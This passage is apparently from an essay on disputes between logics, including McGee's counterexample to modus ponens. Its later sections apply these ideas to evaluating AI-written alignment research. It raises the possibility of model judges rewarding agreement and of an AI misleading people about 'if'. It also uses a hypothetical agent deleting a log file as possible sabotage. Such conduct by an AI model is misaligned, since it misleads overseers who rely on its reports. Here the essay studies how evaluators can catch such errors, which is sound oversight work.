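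They also explain how to avoid the difficulty for most rules. Physicists can write distributivity down as an extra premise of their theory and use only modus ponens and universal instantiation to derive the prediction. If the prediction fails, they can consider dropping the premise without undermining the derivation. This doesn't work for modus ponens and universal instantiation themselves, because someone has to use them, or restricted versions of them, to get anything from the premises. (Carroll's Tortoise showed why no list of premises could take their place.)

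Even a successful change wouldn't necessarily show which rules are valid. Valid rules also hold in imaginary situations with different laws of physics, and Boghossian and Wright ask why success in actual physics should make anyone confident that a rule holds there.

### Disputes that can still be settled

People can compare two logics fairly if the comparison needs only rules that both sides accept. For this reason, Boghossian allows that Quine's procedure might settle the dispute about distributivity. The procedure could not settle a dispute with someone who used "tonk", because tonk would let that person infer that the evidence favoured either side.

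The dispute over McGee's example also passes this test. McGee's supporters can argue that modus ponens is invalid if it sometimes leads from truths to a falsehood, and that it sometimes does, so it is invalid. This argument itself uses modus ponens, but its conclusion contains no "if", so their restricted rule permits it. They therefore don't rely on the part of modus ponens that they reject, and their opponents accept the inference too. The two sides disagree about whether sentence 3 was really false or unacceptable.

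Shared rules let people discuss such a dispute, but they don't guarantee that it will be settled, because one philosopher may care more about keeping logic simple and another about matching ordinary speech. Martin and Hjortland (2020), in *Logical Predictivism*, defend the view that logicians choose theories much as other scientists do, with predictions playing an important part. On this approach, one could treat McGee's example as a failed prediction. The theory that "if" obeys both exportation and modus ponens predicts that people who accepted the polls would accept sentence 3, and they didn't. However, such a test uses people's judgements about arguments as data, so if nearly everyone affirmed the consequent, a theory that endorsed that inference would do well.

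Another problem arises if each of two logics favours the other. Someone who compared them using the first would switch to the second, compare them again and switch back. Woods proposes a constraint that would prevent this, called Logical Partisanhood. Roughly, people should move to a new logic only if both it and their present logic support the judgement that moving is no worse than staying. But the constraint might trap people who started with a bad logic, if every alternative looked worse by that logic.

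### AI-written philosophy

Some AI alignment research consists mainly of conceptual arguments, for example about what it would mean for a model to deceive someone. Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025) treats this work as harder to evaluate than empirical work, in which experiments provide feedback. Evaluators can examine the finished argument or the process that produced it.

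A judge that examines the argument may just compare the conclusion with the judge's own opinion, as the judges in Sun and colleagues' experiments often did with mathematics. In philosophy, that would reward agreement with the judge. Examining the process might mean trusting a model because it does well in subjects with answer keys. But mathematicians use the "if" of the truth table, so a model could have a perfect record in mathematics and still mislead people about "if" sentences in ordinary English.

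This could matter in practice. Suppose an AI system investigates why an agent deleted a log file. The evidence makes sabotage 70% likely, a software fault 25% likely and a deliberate tidy-up 5% likely. The system's report argues:

1. If the deletion was deliberate, then if it wasn't sabotage, it was a tidy-up.
2. The deletion was probably deliberate.
3. So, probably, if it wasn't sabotage, it was a tidy-up.

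Somebody records line 3 as a finding. A month later, investigators rule out sabotage, apply the finding and conclude that the agent was tidying up. They don't look for a software fault, although its probability is now 25 out of 30, or 83%.

An evaluator that followed the truth table could approve line 3, and one that agreed with McGee would reject it, but both could identify the investigators' later reliance on it as a mistake. Under the truth-table reading, the finding was 75% likely, but mostly because sabotage was likely, so ruling out sabotage removed most of its support. Both evaluators can do this arithmetic and recommend looking for the fault, even while the dispute about modus ponens is unresolved.

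Human judges may also share a disputed rule. Philosophers who learned logic from the same textbooks might all approve line 3, and a model judge trained on their verdicts would probably approve it too. A panel that included people known to disagree about the rule would be more informative. If they all accepted the argument, it would probably not be because of that rule, and if they split, their reasons would show where the argument depended on it.

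### What a check can still test

An evaluator can test whether a reasoner is consistent without deciding which rule is right. It can reword a question and see whether the answer changes, as in the example about Fido, or check whether an author who relies on an inference in one chapter rejects it in another where the result is unwelcome. Failing such a test shows that something is wrong, but passing shows much less. The smallest Qwen model, for example, was perfectly consistent about English syllogisms because it said yes to all of them.

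Evaluators can also look for hidden premises. The report on the log file relies on exportation to get line 1 and on unrestricted modus ponens to get line 3. If the author has to state the disputed principles as premises, as physicists could with distributivity, readers can see what they are asked to accept. Lean can already list the axioms a proof depends on. It derives excluded middle from an axiom of choice, so an intuitionist can use the list to check whether a proof relies on that axiom.

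A third test is whether a conclusion follows under each of the rival rules. "Look for a software fault" does, but "if it wasn't sabotage, it was a tidy-up" follows only if "if" is read according to the truth table. When a conclusion depends on one side's rule, the evaluator can report which rule it needs and let the reader decide. This test requires an evaluator to apply rules it wouldn't normally follow, and the results from Ozeki and colleagues suggest that prompting a single model to do so is unreliable. It would be safer to use a separate formal checker for each logic where the argument can be formalised, and people from each side of the dispute where it can't. The test still covers only rivals that somebody has thought of. Before 1985, few people checking an argument would have considered an exception to modus ponens for one "if" inside another.
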